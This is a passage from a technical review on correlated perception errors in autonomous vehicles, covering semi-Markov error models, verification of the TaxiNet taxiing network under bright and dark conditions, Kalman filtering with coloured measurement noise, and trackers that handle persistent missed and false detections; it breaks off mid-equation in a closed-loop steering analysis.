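In every model so far, the length of a bad spell has a geometric distribution, so the most likely length is one frame. If the average is 20 frames, 5% of spells last a single frame and 5% last 60 or more. This distribution poorly describes the glare at the end of a tunnel, which lasts about the same time on every trip.

Semi-Markov models replace the constant probability with an explicit distribution of lengths. When the mode changes, the model draws the length of the new spell and keeps the mode fixed until that time has passed. How much this matters depends on the number of misses that cause a crash. Compare the geometric case with two alternatives that have the same average of 20 frames and the same 5% share of time:

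| Length of bad spells | Five given frames missed | Fourteen given frames missed |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 frames | 1.4% | 0.09% |
| Geometric | 1.4% | 0.13% |
| 90% last 5 frames, 10% last 155 | 1.4% | 0.19% |

For five misses, the distribution of spell lengths hardly matters as long as the spells last at least five frames. For 14 misses, the last case is twice as dangerous as the first, because a few very long spells make up most of the time in the bad mode.

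An ordinary model checker can still handle a semi-Markov model if the state includes a counter for the frames remaining in the spell. A fixed spell length of 20 frames turns one bad mode into 20, and lengths of up to 155 frames turn it into 155. An approximation with fewer states uses several bad modes with the same miss rate. Placing them one after another makes the spell length less variable, and choosing between a short-lived and a long-lived mode at the start of the spell makes it more variable.

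### Bright and dark taxiways

Watson and colleagues avoid estimating hidden modes by having a domain expert name the conditions and supply a labelled dataset for each. They split the images for TaxiNet, the Boeing taxiing network, into bright and dark. The network estimated the aircraft's heading class correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones.

The errors in dark images also favour one side. When the aircraft was on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the network's most common answer in the dark was that the aircraft had turned to one particular side. It gave this answer 621 times and the right answer 499 times. In bright images, it gave the right answer 964 times and the same wrong answer 44 times. A controller that corrects for a turn that did not happen will steer the aircraft off the line, and errors in the same direction add up.

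For each condition, Watson and colleagues build a separate Markov chain with the same 15 vehicle states. They call a condition that lasts a fixed number of steps a "scenario", and their TaxiNet scenarios each last 20 steps. The effect of a whole scenario fits into a matrix $A$, which gives the probabilities of moving between safe states, and a vector $b$, which gives the probability of failure from each safe state. Two scenarios in a row have the summary

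$$(A_1, b_1)\,(A_2, b_2) = (A_1 A_2,\; b_1 + A_1 b_2).$$

The aircraft can fail during the first scenario, or survive it and fail during the second. Once the computer has calculated the summaries, analyzing long sequences takes almost no additional time. Calculating both TaxiNet summaries took about 80 seconds, whereas applying PRISM directly to 64 bright scenarios in a row took 482 seconds.

Failure here means ending up more than 8 m from the centre line or more than 35° off course. The table shows the highest probability of failure within two scenarios for two sets of starting positions. In the first set, the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting on the line and pointing straight along it. In the second, it has at least a 90% probability of starting within 4.8 m of the line, at any heading.

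| Lighting | Starts on the line and straight | Starts within 4.8 m, any heading |
|---|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| Pooled data | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The last row uses a single table for all images, which is equivalent to redrawing the lighting at every step. If half of all journeys were bright throughout and the other half dark throughout, the first column's figures would average 29%, close to the pooled 31%. Pooling therefore barely distorts the average risk here, probably because wrong headings are so common in the dark that the aircraft can leave the taxiway without a rare run of them. But the pooled figure does not show that a dark journey is 18 times as dangerous as a bright one. From the wider set of starting positions, darkness in the first half of the journey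 is much worse than darkness in the second, presumably because an aircraft that starts at an angle needs reliable perception to straighten up.

These sequences are fixed in advance. For unknown sequences, Watson and colleagues prove a rule that bounds the failure probability for any order of conditions. The analyst looks for a set $\varphi$ of probability distributions over the safe states with two properties. Starting from any distribution in $\varphi$, each scenario fails with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If it does not fail, the distribution at its end is again in $\varphi$. After $k$ scenarios in any order, the probability of failure is then at most

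$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^k.$$

The proof works by induction. The aircraft survives each scenario with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, and the second property ensures that the next scenario starts from a distribution to which the same bound applies. The constraint solver Z3 checks the two properties for a candidate set. If they fail, the analyst tries a larger $\varepsilon$.

For mixtures of bright and dark scenarios, the researchers found a suitable set with $\varepsilon = 0.306$. This limits the failure probability to 52% after two scenarios and 84% after five, so the bound is of little practical use. For bright scenarios alone, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ works, and the failure probability over ten in a row is at most 9.6%. The 55.1% figure for two dark scenarios is consistent with the 52% bound because the worst starting position, which produces that figure, lies outside the set $\varphi$.

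The method gave similar results for a simulated F1Tenth model race car, which steers by LiDAR. The conditions are left turns, right turns and straight sections, each lasting up to 30 steps. From a good starting position, the car failed in at most 6.9% of runs through four right turns and at most 33.8% through four left turns, and it never failed on four straight sections. The value of $\varepsilon$ was 0.13 for any mixture of right turns and straights, but 0.74 when left turns were included. Watson and colleagues warn that these numbers come from highly simplified models. The race car's controller also receives the type of track section from a perfect detector, so the guarantee does not cover a car that has to recognise the turn itself.

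Unlike a hidden Markov model, this approach needs no probabilities for changes in the weather or the light, which are hard to measure. However, the bound has to allow for the most damaging order of conditions, and it covers only sequences of complete scenarios. Modeling an aircraft that enters a shadow for seven steps requires an additional seven-step scenario, and shorter scenarios mean a larger $k$. Within each scenario, Watson and colleagues assume that the lighting and the discrete state fully determine the probabilities of the network's outputs, so errors in the dark are independent from one step to the next. They leave gradual changes in conditions to future work.

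### Two error models for driving simulators

Researchers face the same choices when they generate realistic errors for a simulator. Piazzoni and colleagues describe the error model in *PEM* as a hidden Markov model, but its state, detected or missed, appears directly in the data, so they could fit it by counting instead of using the Baum-Welch algorithm. Each combination of zone and visibility has seven parameters: two for detection and five for the size and direction of position errors. The model accounts for time through the persistence of the detected or missed state and the object's movement between zones.

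The model has no condition specific to the object or the day. Two cars in the same zone with the same visibility follow the same chain, even if one is black and the other white. If their miss rates differ, the model combines them, just as the simple chain combines good and bad modes in the worked example, and produces too few very long bursts of misses.

Validation might not reveal that an error model gets the order of errors in time wrong. Piazzoni and colleagues write that an error model is valid only if the car behaves as it would with the real perception system. Testing this for a model based on real recordings would require physical experiments. A simpler check, which they call arguably less effective, compares the size and distribution of the errors. Reordering the errors in time would not change its result.

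Their simulations do show why safety analysis should cover the whole loop. With the camera-only system, the car drove safely behind a slower vehicle in only 38.4% of runs. When the researchers combined this scenario with a pedestrian stepping into the road, every sensor setup did better than in the separate scenarios, because the car drove more slowly with two potential obstacles ahead.

Listo Zec and colleagues studied position errors, which a hidden mode alone cannot adequately model. They trained on about 12,000 recordings of individual tracked objects from European country roads and motorways, and validated on about 2,000 more. The sensor combined radar and camera data, and a roof-mounted LiDAR supplied the reference positions. They observed that the errors change slowly and depend on the surroundings and the car's own motion.

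A standard hidden Markov model draws each error independently once the mode is fixed, so the simulated error jumps about from frame to frame. The "autoregressive input-output" version changes this in two ways. The average error in mode $i$ now depends on the previous error $Y_{t-1}$ and on a set of inputs $X_t$, such as the car's speed, the object's length and its direction from the car:

$$\mu_{i,t} = \mu_i\,(1 + a_i X_t + b_i Y_{t-1}).$$

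The probabilities of switching between modes also depend on $X_t$. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained an intermediate version with constant switching probabilities. They compared the models using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

| Model | Distance for the errors | Distance for the frame-to-frame changes | Average deviation from the real errors |
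|---|---|---|---|
| Standard hidden Markov model | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| With previous error, constant switching | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.71 |
| With previous error and input-dependent switching | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.67 |

The standard model reproduces the overall distribution of errors almost as well as the full version, so a test that ignores the order of the errors would rate the two as nearly equal. But the standard model is by far the worst at reproducing how the error changes between frames. Listo Zec and colleagues prefer the full version, although the intermediate one gave the validation data a higher likelihood and matched the frame-to-frame changes better.

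Their model covers only objects that the sensor detected, so it does not represent missed detections, and they had not yet used it in a simulated drive. A formal safety analysis could adopt the same structure by adding the previous error to the state. Because that error is continuous, the analyst would have to divide it into ranges. Ten ranges and four modes would multiply the number of vehicle states by 40.

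### Recent verification work

Formal verification methods from 2025 and 2026 rarely appear to include a hidden condition that switches at random. Watson and colleagues come closest, using named conditions that occur in a fixed or arbitrary order. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead uses conformal prediction to derive error bounds from calibration data, and these bounds vary with the system's state. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) checks whether a system stays safe up to a given time under the worst possible sequence of errors. This covers any hidden condition whose errors stay within the permitted range, but it does not give the probability of an accident.

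The interval method of Cleaveland and colleagues could handle modes without new theory. Each distance band would have one interval for glare and another for clear conditions, and the switching probabilities could also be intervals. The analyst would need recordings labelled by condition, or sequences long enough to infer the condition.

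## Filtering and tracking when detector errors are correlated

Most trackers rely on a filter, which combines successive detections of an object into one estimate of its position and speed. The standard filter also calculates how uncertain that estimate is, assuming that detection errors are independent from one frame to the next. If errors persist across frames, the filter underestimates this uncertainty. The underestimate affects both the tracker, which matches detections to objects, and the controller, which sets how much distance to keep.

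### The Kalman filter as a weighted average

The Kalman filter alternates between predicting and correcting. For the braking car, it uses the last estimate and the car's own motion to predict the distance to the stopped vehicle, $\hat x^-$, with variance $P^-$. The detector then supplies a distance $z$, whose error has variance $R$. The new estimate is a weighted average of the two:

$$\hat x = (1-K)\,\hat x^- + K z, \qquad K = \frac{P^-}{P^- + R}, \qquad P = (1-K)\,P^-.$$

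If the prediction is 20 m and the detection 19 m, both with a standard deviation of 1 m, then $K = 0.5$ and the estimate is 19.5 m with a standard deviation of 0.71 m. If the detection had a standard deviation of 3 m, $K$ would be 0.1 and the estimate 19.9 m.

Real trackers estimate several quantities at once. For camera images, as Adžemović, Tadić and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Kalman Filters*, the state typically contains eight numbers: the position and size of the box around the object, and the rates at which these four values change. The same two steps then use matrices:

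$$\hat x^- = F \hat x, \qquad P^- = F P F^\top + Q,$$
$$K = P^- H^\top (H P^- H^\top + R)^{-1}, \qquad \hat x^+ = \hat x^- + K(z - H\hat x^-), \qquad P^+ = (I - KH)\,P^-.$$

$F$ describes how the object moves, $Q$ describes how much its motion can deviate from this, and $H$ describes which parts of the state the detector measures. The detections $z$ do not appear in the formulas for $K$ and $P$. The filter therefore calculates the same uncertainty $P$ whether the detector's errors change in every frame or stay the same for a minute.

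These formulas are correct only for white noise. *Recursive KalmanNet* (2025) notes that the filter is the best possible estimator if the noise is white and Gaussian, and still the best linear one if it is white with another distribution. Tracking papers often assume white noise without testing for it. *Observation-Centric SORT* (2022), a paper on tracking in camera images, treats errors at different time steps as independent and calls this reasonable for object detections. However, position errors changed slowly in Listo Zec and colleagues' road recordings, which is evidence against independence.

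### What correlated noise does to the estimate

The simplest model of coloured noise is first-order noise, in which each error is a fraction of the previous one plus a fresh random part:

$$v_k = r\,v_{k-1} + w_k.$$

Here $r$ is the correlation between errors in neighbouring frames, and $w_k$ is white noise. Errors $j$ frames apart have correlation $r^j$. If the error has variance $\sigma^2$, then $w_k$ has variance $(1-r^2)\sigma^2$.

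Suppose the car and the vehicle ahead are both standing still. The filter then averages all the detections, and after $n$ frames it calculates a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. The actual variance of a long average also includes the correlations between frames:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + 2r + 2r^2 + \dots\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}.$$

For $r = 0.9$, the last factor is 19, so an average over 1,000 frames is only as accurate as one over about 53 independent frames. If a single detection has a standard deviation of 1 m, the filter calculates a standard deviation of 3 cm for the average, but the actual one is 14 cm. Over ten frames, or one second, the filter calculates 32 cm and the actual value is 85 cm, so the average is only slightly more accurate than a single detection.

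If the errors last the same number of seconds at both frame rates, doubling the frame rate helps as little here as it does for bursts of misses, because the factor also doubles, from 19 to 38.

The discrepancy is smaller for a filter that tracks a moving object, because old detections lose their weight. Suppose the filter allows the distance to change unpredictably by about 22 cm per frame, and $\sigma$ is again 1 m. Its gain settles at $K = 0.2$, and it calculates a standard deviation of 0.45 m. With $r = 0.9$, the actual standard deviation is 0.88 m, so the actual variance is almost four times the calculated one.

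The innovation, which is the difference between a detection and its prediction, does not reveal this overconfidence. Successive errors are similar, so a new detection usually lies close to a prediction that contains the same error. In this example the innovations have a standard deviation of 0.73 m, although the filter's formulas give 1.12 m. An engineer who checked only the size of the innovations would conclude that $R$ was too large and reduce it, which would make the estimate even more overconfident.

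### Data association and safety margins

A tracker uses its calculated uncertainty to decide which detection belongs to which object. Many trackers accept a detection only if its innovation is within a "gate" of, for example, three standard deviations. When one detector's errors are correlated, its detections usually pass this test because their errors are similar. The gate can wrongly reject a measurement with a different error, such as one from a second sensor.

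Suppose a camera with $\sigma = 1$ m and $r = 0.9$ has observed the stopped vehicle for 50 frames while the car was also stopped. The filter calculates a standard deviation of 14 cm for its estimate, but the actual value is 56 cm. A LiDAR that is accurate to 20 cm now detects the vehicle. The gate extends 73 cm to either side of the prediction, so the tracker rejects the correct LiDAR detection 21% of the time instead of the expected 0.3%. It may then start a second track beside the first, or continue with only the camera's poorer estimate.

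If the controller keeps an extra margin of three calculated standard deviations, 42 cm in this example, the other vehicle is closer than the margin allows for in 22% of cases instead of 0.13%. Osterburg, Schütte and Bertram (2026), in *CANMOT*, write that when planning software uses the uncertainty, overestimating it makes the car needlessly cautious and underestimating it may make the car unsafe.

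### Adding the noise to the state

If the error persists, the filter can estimate it along with the position. This method, which Kalman himself suggested, puts the noise $v$ into the state:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x_{k+1} \\ v_{k+1} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} F & 0 \\ 0 & rI \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x_k \\ v_k \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} q_k \\ w_{k+1} \end{bmatrix}, \qquad z_k = \begin{bmatrix} H & I \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} x_k \\ v_k \end{bmatrix},$$

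where $q_k$ is the random part of the object's motion. Both noise terms are now white, so the standard equations apply. Fraser (1967), in *Correcting Fixed Dimension Kalman Gain Vectors to Account for Colored Measurement Noise*, a memo on the lunar module's autopilot, already calls augmentation the usual method. To save computation, Fraser instead proposed correcting the gains without enlarging the state. He expected this to give a worse estimate than augmentation but a better one than ignoring the correlation.

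Augmentation improves the filter's calculated uncertainty more than its estimate. For the standing vehicle after 50 frames, the best possible estimator that knows $r = 0.9$ has a standard deviation of 53 cm, only slightly less than the plain average's 56 cm. But the augmented filter correctly calculates its standard deviation as 53 cm, instead of the 14 cm calculated without augmentation.

The measurement equation no longer contains any noise, so each update determines the sum of position and error exactly and leaves the covariance matrix $P$ singular. *Estimation Using Sampled-Data Containing Sequentially Correlated Noise* (Bryson and Henrikson, 1967) explains when this causes numerical trouble. If the samples are close together compared with the time over which the system changes, almost no new uncertainty enters between two measurements. The matrix that the filter has to invert is then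 nearly zero, and rounding errors can dominate the result. A camera that delivers many frames a second could realistically meet this condition.

Behera and Kenley (2025), in *Influence Diagrams for Robust Multi-Target Tracking*, simulated two moving objects with first-order noise and compared a standard tracker with one that uses an equivalent calculation without matrix inversion. With white noise, the two agreed to within a millionth. With $r = 0.9$ and the noise included in the state, the typical position error was over 12 m for the standard tracker and about 6.3 m for the other. They attribute the difference to numerical stability. The errors also grew with $r$ partly because they held the fresh part $w$ at 3 m, so the total noise rose from 3 m at $r = 0$ to 6.9 m at $r = 0.9$. This does not affect the comparison between the two trackers at the same $r$.

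### Differencing the measurements

Bryson and Henrikson avoid the larger state by subtracting a fraction of the previous measurement from the current one:

$$\zeta_k = z_{k+1} - r z_k = (HF - rH)\,x_k + Hq_k + w_{k+1}.$$

The persistent part of the error cancels, so the only noise left in $\zeta_k$ is white. The filter needs one extra term because the object's random motion $q_k$ affects both the state and the differenced measurement. It also needs a separate first step, since a single measurement gives no difference. The state keeps its original size, and the filter avoids the problematic inversion provided that the noise in $\zeta_k$ affects every measured quantity. The method appeared in a journal in 1968 and remains a standard alternative to augmentation.

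For the standing vehicle, the equation becomes $\zeta_k = 0.1\,x + w_{k+1}$. The difference contains only a tenth of the distance $x$, and the noise has variance $0.19\,\sigma^2$. Solving for $x$ gives an estimate with variance $0.19\,\sigma^2/0.01 = 19\,\sigma^2$. Each differenced measurement carries one nineteenth of the information of an independent one, which explains the earlier factor.

Differencing is awkward for a detector that misses objects, because the previous measurement may not exist. If the last measurement was $m$ frames ago, the filter has to subtract $r^m$ times that measurement and recalculate the noise. An augmented filter skips the correction in the missed frames.

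### Inflating the covariance

An engineer who wants to keep the standard filter can enlarge $R$. Multiplying it by $(1+r)/(1-r)$ gives the right uncertainty for a long average over a stationary object. For the moving object in the earlier example, it makes the filter too cautious:

| Filter ($r = 0.9$, $\sigma = 1$ m) | Calculated standard deviation | Actual standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the noise as white | 0.45 m | 0.88 m |
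| Multiplies $R$ by 19 | 0.97 m | 0.89 m |
| Models the correlation | 0.78 m | 0.78 m |

Inflation leaves the accuracy almost unchanged here, but the calculated uncertainty no longer understates the actual error. However, inflation also reduces the weight $K$ of a new detection from 0.2 to 0.05, so the filter takes about four times as long to respond when the vehicle ahead starts to move.

If the correlation is unknown, covariance intersection is another way to combine measurements. It chooses a weight $\omega$ between 0 and 1 and sets

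$$P^{-1} = \omega\,A^{-1} + (1-\omega)\,B^{-1},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the covariances of the two sources. The result is never overconfident, whatever the correlation between them. For a single quantity such as distance, however, the smallest variance this formula allows is that of the better source, so a second detection of equal quality adds nothing. According to Yoon and Barfoot (2023), in *Towards Consistent Batch State Estimation Using a Time-Correlated Measurement Noise Model*, the method tends to be more conservative than users want, and adjusting the inflation by hand may be impractical in complex applications.

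### Estimating a whole trajectory at once

Yoon and Barfoot instead treat all the measurements together. A batch estimator looks for the trajectory that best explains every measurement, and it weights the errors by the inverse of their joint covariance matrix. For 3,000 time steps this matrix is very large, and correlated noise fills it with non-zero entries. For first-order noise, though, its inverse is non-zero only on the diagonal and directly beside it. The estimator then minimises

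$$\frac{1}{2(1-r^2)\,\sigma^2} \sum_k (e_k - r\,e_{k-1})^2$$

plus a term for the motion model, where $e_k$ is the measurement error at step $k$. This is differencing applied to the errors. For noise with a longer memory, each term includes up to $b$ earlier errors. Yoon and Barfoot learn the coefficients from recordings with known true positions, by regressing each error on the preceding ones. The coefficients can also depend on measured features, such as the number of visible landmarks.

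One way to test whether an estimator is overconfident is to divide its squared error by its calculated variance and average over time. For a three-dimensional state the result should be 3, and larger values mean overconfidence. In 100 simulated trials with $r = 0.9$, the estimator with $b = 1$ passed a statistical test at two confidence levels, while an estimator that ignored the correlation was overconfident in every trial.

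They then used about 20 minutes of data from a robot with a laser rangefinder, which drove around a set of tubes while a motion-capture system recorded its position:

| Earlier errors included ($b$) | Consistency (ideal 3) | Position error | Rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5 | 2.21 cm | 0.0152 rad |
| 1 | 5.32 | 2.07 cm | 0.0137 rad |
| 5 | 3.91 | 2.05 cm | 0.0136 rad |

Position accuracy improved by only 7%, but most of the overconfidence disappeared, as the calculation for the standing vehicle would suggest. A stricter test over whole trajectories still failed for most settings, which the researchers suspect is partly due to small errors in the motion-capture reference.

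A car cannot use future measurements, so it would have to run the method over a sliding window of recent frames. Yoon and Barfoot leave this to future work. With $b = 5$, the method took about six seconds to process five minutes of data.

### An unknown or changing correlation

Augmentation and differencing both need a value for $r$, and both are sensitive to small errors in it. An average over 1,000 frames is as precise as an average over about 53 independent frames if $r = 0.9$, but fewer than six if $r = 0.99$. For the moving object, a filter designed for $r = 0.9$ would calculate a standard deviation of 0.78 m if the true $r$ were 0.99, but the actual standard deviation would be 1.01 m, no better than that of a single detection.

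Behera and Kenley also tested filters with the wrong parameters. With correlation and noise both set too low, the standard tracker's error exceeded 45 m after 200 steps, while the tracker without matrix inversion reached about 12 m. With both set too high, the errors reached about 80 m and 45 m, respectively. The noise in the second test had a standard deviation of only 1.1 m, so the trackers had probably matched detections to the wrong objects.

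Assuming the largest plausible $r$ is cautious for position but not for speed. The table gives the errors when a car estimates a vehicle's position from the average of ten frames, or its speed from the slope of a straight line through them:

| $r$ | Position error | Speed error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 m | 1.1 m/s |
| 0.7 | 0.64 m | 1.6 m/s |
| 0.9 | 0.85 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.99 | 0.98 m | 0.5 m/s |

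An error that barely changes shifts every position by nearly the same amount, so it has little effect on the slope. A filter that assumed $r = 0.99$ would therefore understate the speed error by a factor of three if $r$ were really 0.7. The speed error also determines how far a track drifts during a run of missed detections. *Observation-Centric SORT* shows that the variance of the predicted position grows with the square of the number of frames without a detection. After ten missed frames, or one second, a speed error of 1.6 m/s shifts the predicted position by 1.6 m.

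Satellite navigation errors can also drift slowly, and *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (2020) bounds first-order Gauss-Markov errors whose parameters are uncertain. Applying such an approach to a learned detector would require a justified range for $r$.

A filter could also learn the correlation while it runs. Almuhaihi and Bernstein (2026), in *An Adaptive Kalman Filter that Learns the Coloring Dynamics*, adjust the model until the innovations are white. Their method handles coloured process noise, meaning persistent deviations in the object's motion, and assumes white measurement noise. If a detector's errors persist, the innovations are also correlated, and this filter would model the persistence as part of the object's motion.

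The correlation can also change during a drive. When the car moves faster, neighbouring frames differ more, so $r$ probably falls. When it stops behind another vehicle, $r$ may approach 1. Yoon and Barfoot's feature-dependent coefficients could follow these changes, but only for conditions that the features describe and the training data include.

### A constant bias

As $r$ approaches 1, the noise becomes a constant offset, as with the lorry that the detector always places one metre too close. The filter can include this bias $b$ in its state and model each measurement as $z = x + b$ plus white noise. But adding one metre to $x$ and subtracting one metre from $b$ leaves every measurement unchanged, so no filter can determine $x$ and $b$ separately from this detector's data, however long the detector observes the lorry.

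Including the bias is still useful because it limits how far the calculated uncertainty can shrink. If the analyst gives $b$ a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the standard deviation of the distance never falls below 0.5 m. The filter can estimate some other kinds of systematic error. If the detector overestimates all distances by 5% and the car drives 10 m towards a stopped vehicle, the reported distance falls by 10.5 m, which the filter can compare with the 10 m measured by the wheel sensors.

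A tracker needs another source of information to separate a constant bias from the position. Motro and Ghosh tracked vehicles with a camera-based detector, which estimates distance poorly, and data from six of the 64 lasers in a LiDAR. For each vehicle, their tracker stores the bias in the camera's distance estimates, which the LiDAR data make observable.

*CoMET* (2026) applies the same idea to a car that receives object positions from a roadside unit. An error in aligning the two coordinate systems shifts every object in a message by the same amount, $\delta_t$. When both the car and the roadside unit detect an object, the two positions differ by $\delta_t$ plus noise. A single message contains few such objects, so the method tracks the shift over many messages. The method can detect only disagreement between the two observers, so it would miss an error common to both.

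### How trackers built on learned detectors treat noise

The Kalman filter remains a common choice for tracking objects detected by a neural network, and recent work has concentrated on how large to make the measurement noise covariance $R$. *Deep LG-Track* (2025) observes that most trackers use the same $R$ for every detection, and instead adjusts it according to the detector's confidence and how long the track has been lost. *Easy-Poly* (2025) adjusts $R$ according to the size of the innovation, which is unreliable when errors persist because the innovations are then small.

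Some methods measure the noise. *UTrack* (Solano-Carrillo, Sattler and colleagues, 2024) calculates a separate $R$ for every detection from the spread of the overlapping boxes that a detector proposes for each object before it discards all but one. *Adaptive Relative Pose Estimation Framework with Dual Noise Tuning* (2025), which concerns spacecraft approaching one another, runs a network repeatedly on a single image under simulated disturbances and calculates $R$ from the scatter of the outputs. Both procedures measure how much the outputs vary around their own average, so an error that affects all the outputs equally, such as a box that is always too far to the left, does not contribute to $R$, and neither procedure compares successive frames.

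The width of the box around a walking pedestrian oscillates with each step, and *UTrack* uses this rhythm to tell pedestrians apart when they cross paths. Its Kalman filter still treats measurement noise as independent from frame to frame.

*S3KF* (2026) models error correlation only within a frame. It calculates an object's height from its depth, so a depth error affects both values, and it includes this dependence in $R$ to avoid counting the depth twice. It does not address the equivalent mistake of counting the same persistent error again in the next frame. *Optimizing Cooperative Multi-Object Tracking using Graph Signal Processing* (2025) explicitly assumes white noise, and *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) learns one constant $R$ from measurement sequences.

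Osterburg and colleagues checked how well such trackers calculate their uncertainty. They used detections from nuScenes and the consistency measure that Yoon and Barfoot used, but with nine measured quantities, so a correct filter would score no more than 9. Poly-MOT, a leading tracker with hand-tuned noise values, scored about $6 \times 10^{14}$. A version that took $R$ from the detector's actual errors for each class of object scored 20.4. Also tuning $R$ for the best tracking accuracy raised accuracy from 73.5 to 73.8, but it raised the consistency score to 2,092. Tuning for benchmark results can therefore make the calculated uncertainty much worse while barely changing tracking accuracy.

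Correlated errors could explain the remaining overconfidence at 20.4, because an $R$ estimated from single frames cannot represent them, but the study does not test this. Its filters also ignore correlations between the nine quantities and use values of $Q$ tuned for accuracy, and either could contribute to the overconfidence.

None of these trackers estimates how a learned detector's box errors are correlated over time. *CoMET* comes closest, but it tracks persistent error in the alignment between two observers. Yoon and Barfoot mention earlier work by Russell and Reale that combines a network estimating a camera's own motion with a filter that includes the correlated noise in its state. Replacing the filter with a network that processes whole sequences, as Adžemović and colleagues do in one of their methods, might capture correlations implicitly, but it would not provide a value of $r$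 for a safety analyst to check.

### Missed and false detections that persist

Position errors are only part of the problem, because a tracker also has to decide whether an object still exists when detections stop. The usual method applies Bayes' rule. If a real object escapes detection with probability 5% per frame and a track was previously 99.9% certain to be real, its existence probability after three misses is

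$$\frac{0.05^3 \times 0.999}{0.05^3 \times 0.999 + 0.001} \approx 0.11.$$

Three misses by chance would be so rare that the calculation makes it more probable that there was never an object. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, by Motro and Ghosh, gives each object a hidden feature, "detectable" or "not detectable", which changes according to a Markov chain, as in the hidden Markov models above. An object that is not detectable produces no detections, so a detection proves that the object is detectable. After a miss, the tracker uses Bayes' rule to lower the probability that the object is detectable, as in the earlier calculation for hidden glare.

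In Motro and Ghosh's example, objects are detectable 95% of the time, and any departure from this average halves with each frame. An object that was just detected then becomes undetectable with probability 2.5% and stays undetectable with probability 52.5% per frame. If detectable objects are always detected, the probability of three misses in a row is $0.025 \times 0.525^2 \approx 0.7\%$, 55 times what it would be if misses were independent. They give the resulting existence probability as 0.875.

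After the five consecutive misses that cause a collision in the running example, the existence probability would be about 65% with the hidden feature and 0.03% without it. A car that brakes for tracked objects would probably keep braking in the first case. But if the object has really disappeared, the higher probability makes the car brake unnecessarily for longer.

Motro and Ghosh treat false detections similarly, by tracking them as possible objects of a "false" class. In one KITTI recording, the detector mistook a group of objects (a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles) for a vehicle, and gave each detection a 15% chance of being real. If detection errors were independent, four such detections in a row would imply a 99.8% chance that the vehicle was real. Their modified tracker keeps treating the group as possibly false until it disappears as the viewing angle changes. Assuming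 that false objects rarely move and rarely survive a change of perspective helps to separate them from real ones. If a real object has a 99% chance of persisting from one frame to the next and a false one has a 70% chance, a track that starts with a 15% chance of being real reaches 85% after persisting for ten frames.

They tested both changes on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles and measured tracking accuracy. This score reflects missed objects, false objects and confused identities.

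| Detector | Full tracker | Without "detectable" | Without the "false" class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong LiDAR network | 86.6% | 86.4% | 81.4% |
| Simple LiDAR detector | 74.7% | 73.4% | 60.6% |
| Camera with six lasers | 46.5% | 45.7% | 33.4% |

Modelling persistent misses added 0.2 points for the strong detector and 1.3 for the simple one, while modelling persistent false detections added 5.2 and 14.1 respectively. Motro and Ghosh suggest that misses mattered so little with the strong detector because the tracker already accounted for occlusion and the "false" class allowed it to use low-confidence detections safely, which left few unexpected misses.

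Tracking accuracy averages over all vehicles and frames, so it is a poor measure of the "detectable" feature's value for safety. Continuing to track one vehicle on the road ahead through five consecutive missed detections adds only a few correct frames in a test with more than 8,000 annotations, but it could prevent a collision.

The tracker still treats errors in the position and size of its boxes as white noise. Motro and Ghosh acknowledge that this is no more realistic than assuming independent misses and mention state augmentation as a remedy, but they consider short-term position errors less important than detection failures. In simulations by Piazzoni and colleagues, a camera-only system could not drive safely because of its position errors, which suggests that the relative importance of the two kinds of error depends on the sensor.

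## When the controller steers into regions where perception is poor

Filters and trackers treat the sequence of images as fixed. In a closed loop, a perception error changes where the vehicle goes, and therefore which images come next. The network may estimate the state less accurately from the new position, making another error more likely even if the network has no memory and the lighting stays the same.

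This feedback can also help. In the running example, a car that misses the stopped vehicle keeps approaching it, and the vehicle grows in the image, so detection usually becomes easier. For an aircraft that drifts from the runway centre line, detection can become harder, because the camera may capture less of the line the further the aircraft drifts.

### A vehicle steering back to its line

Let $x(k)$ be a vehicle's sideways distance from its line at step $k$, in metres. The network reports $x(k) + e(k)$, where $e(k)$ is the error, and the controller corrects half of the reported offset:

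$$x(k+1) = x(k) - 0.5\,\big(x(k) + e(k)\big).$$

Suppose the error is never larger than $e_0 + g|x(k)|$. Here $e_0$ is the largest error on the line itself, and $g$ is the amount by which this limit grows for each metre of offset. Then

$$|x(k+1)| \leq 0.5\,|x(k)| + 0.5\,\big(e_0 + g|x(k)|\big) = \frac{1+g}{2}\,|x(k)| + \frac{e_0}{2}.$$

If $|x(k)|$ is at most $X$, then $|x(k+1)|$ is also at most $X$ provided that $\frac{1+g}{2}X + \frac{e_0}{2} \leq X$. For $g < 1$, this means $X \geq e_0/(1-g)$. A vehicle that starts within $e_0/(1-g)$ of the line therefore stays there. If it starts further out, each step multiplies its distance beyond this limit by at most $(1+g)/2$.

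The limit cannot be any lower, because if the error always has the largest permitted size and points towards the line, the reported offset at $x = e_0/(1-g)$ is zero and the controller leaves the vehicle there. At $g = 1$ the guarantee no longer holds. With $e_0 = 0.2$ m, the reported offset can then be 0.2 m on the wrong side of the line however far away the vehicle is, and each correction moves the vehicle another 0.1 m outwards. Correcting by any other share of the reported offset between 0 and 1 gives the same limit.

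The worst case needs errors that point the same way at every step. Suppose instead that each error has the largest permitted size but a random direction, independent of earlier directions. The average squared offset then follows

$$E[x(k+1)^2] = \tfrac{1}{4}E[x(k)^2] + \tfrac{1}{4}E\big[(e_0 + g|x(k)|)^2\big],$$

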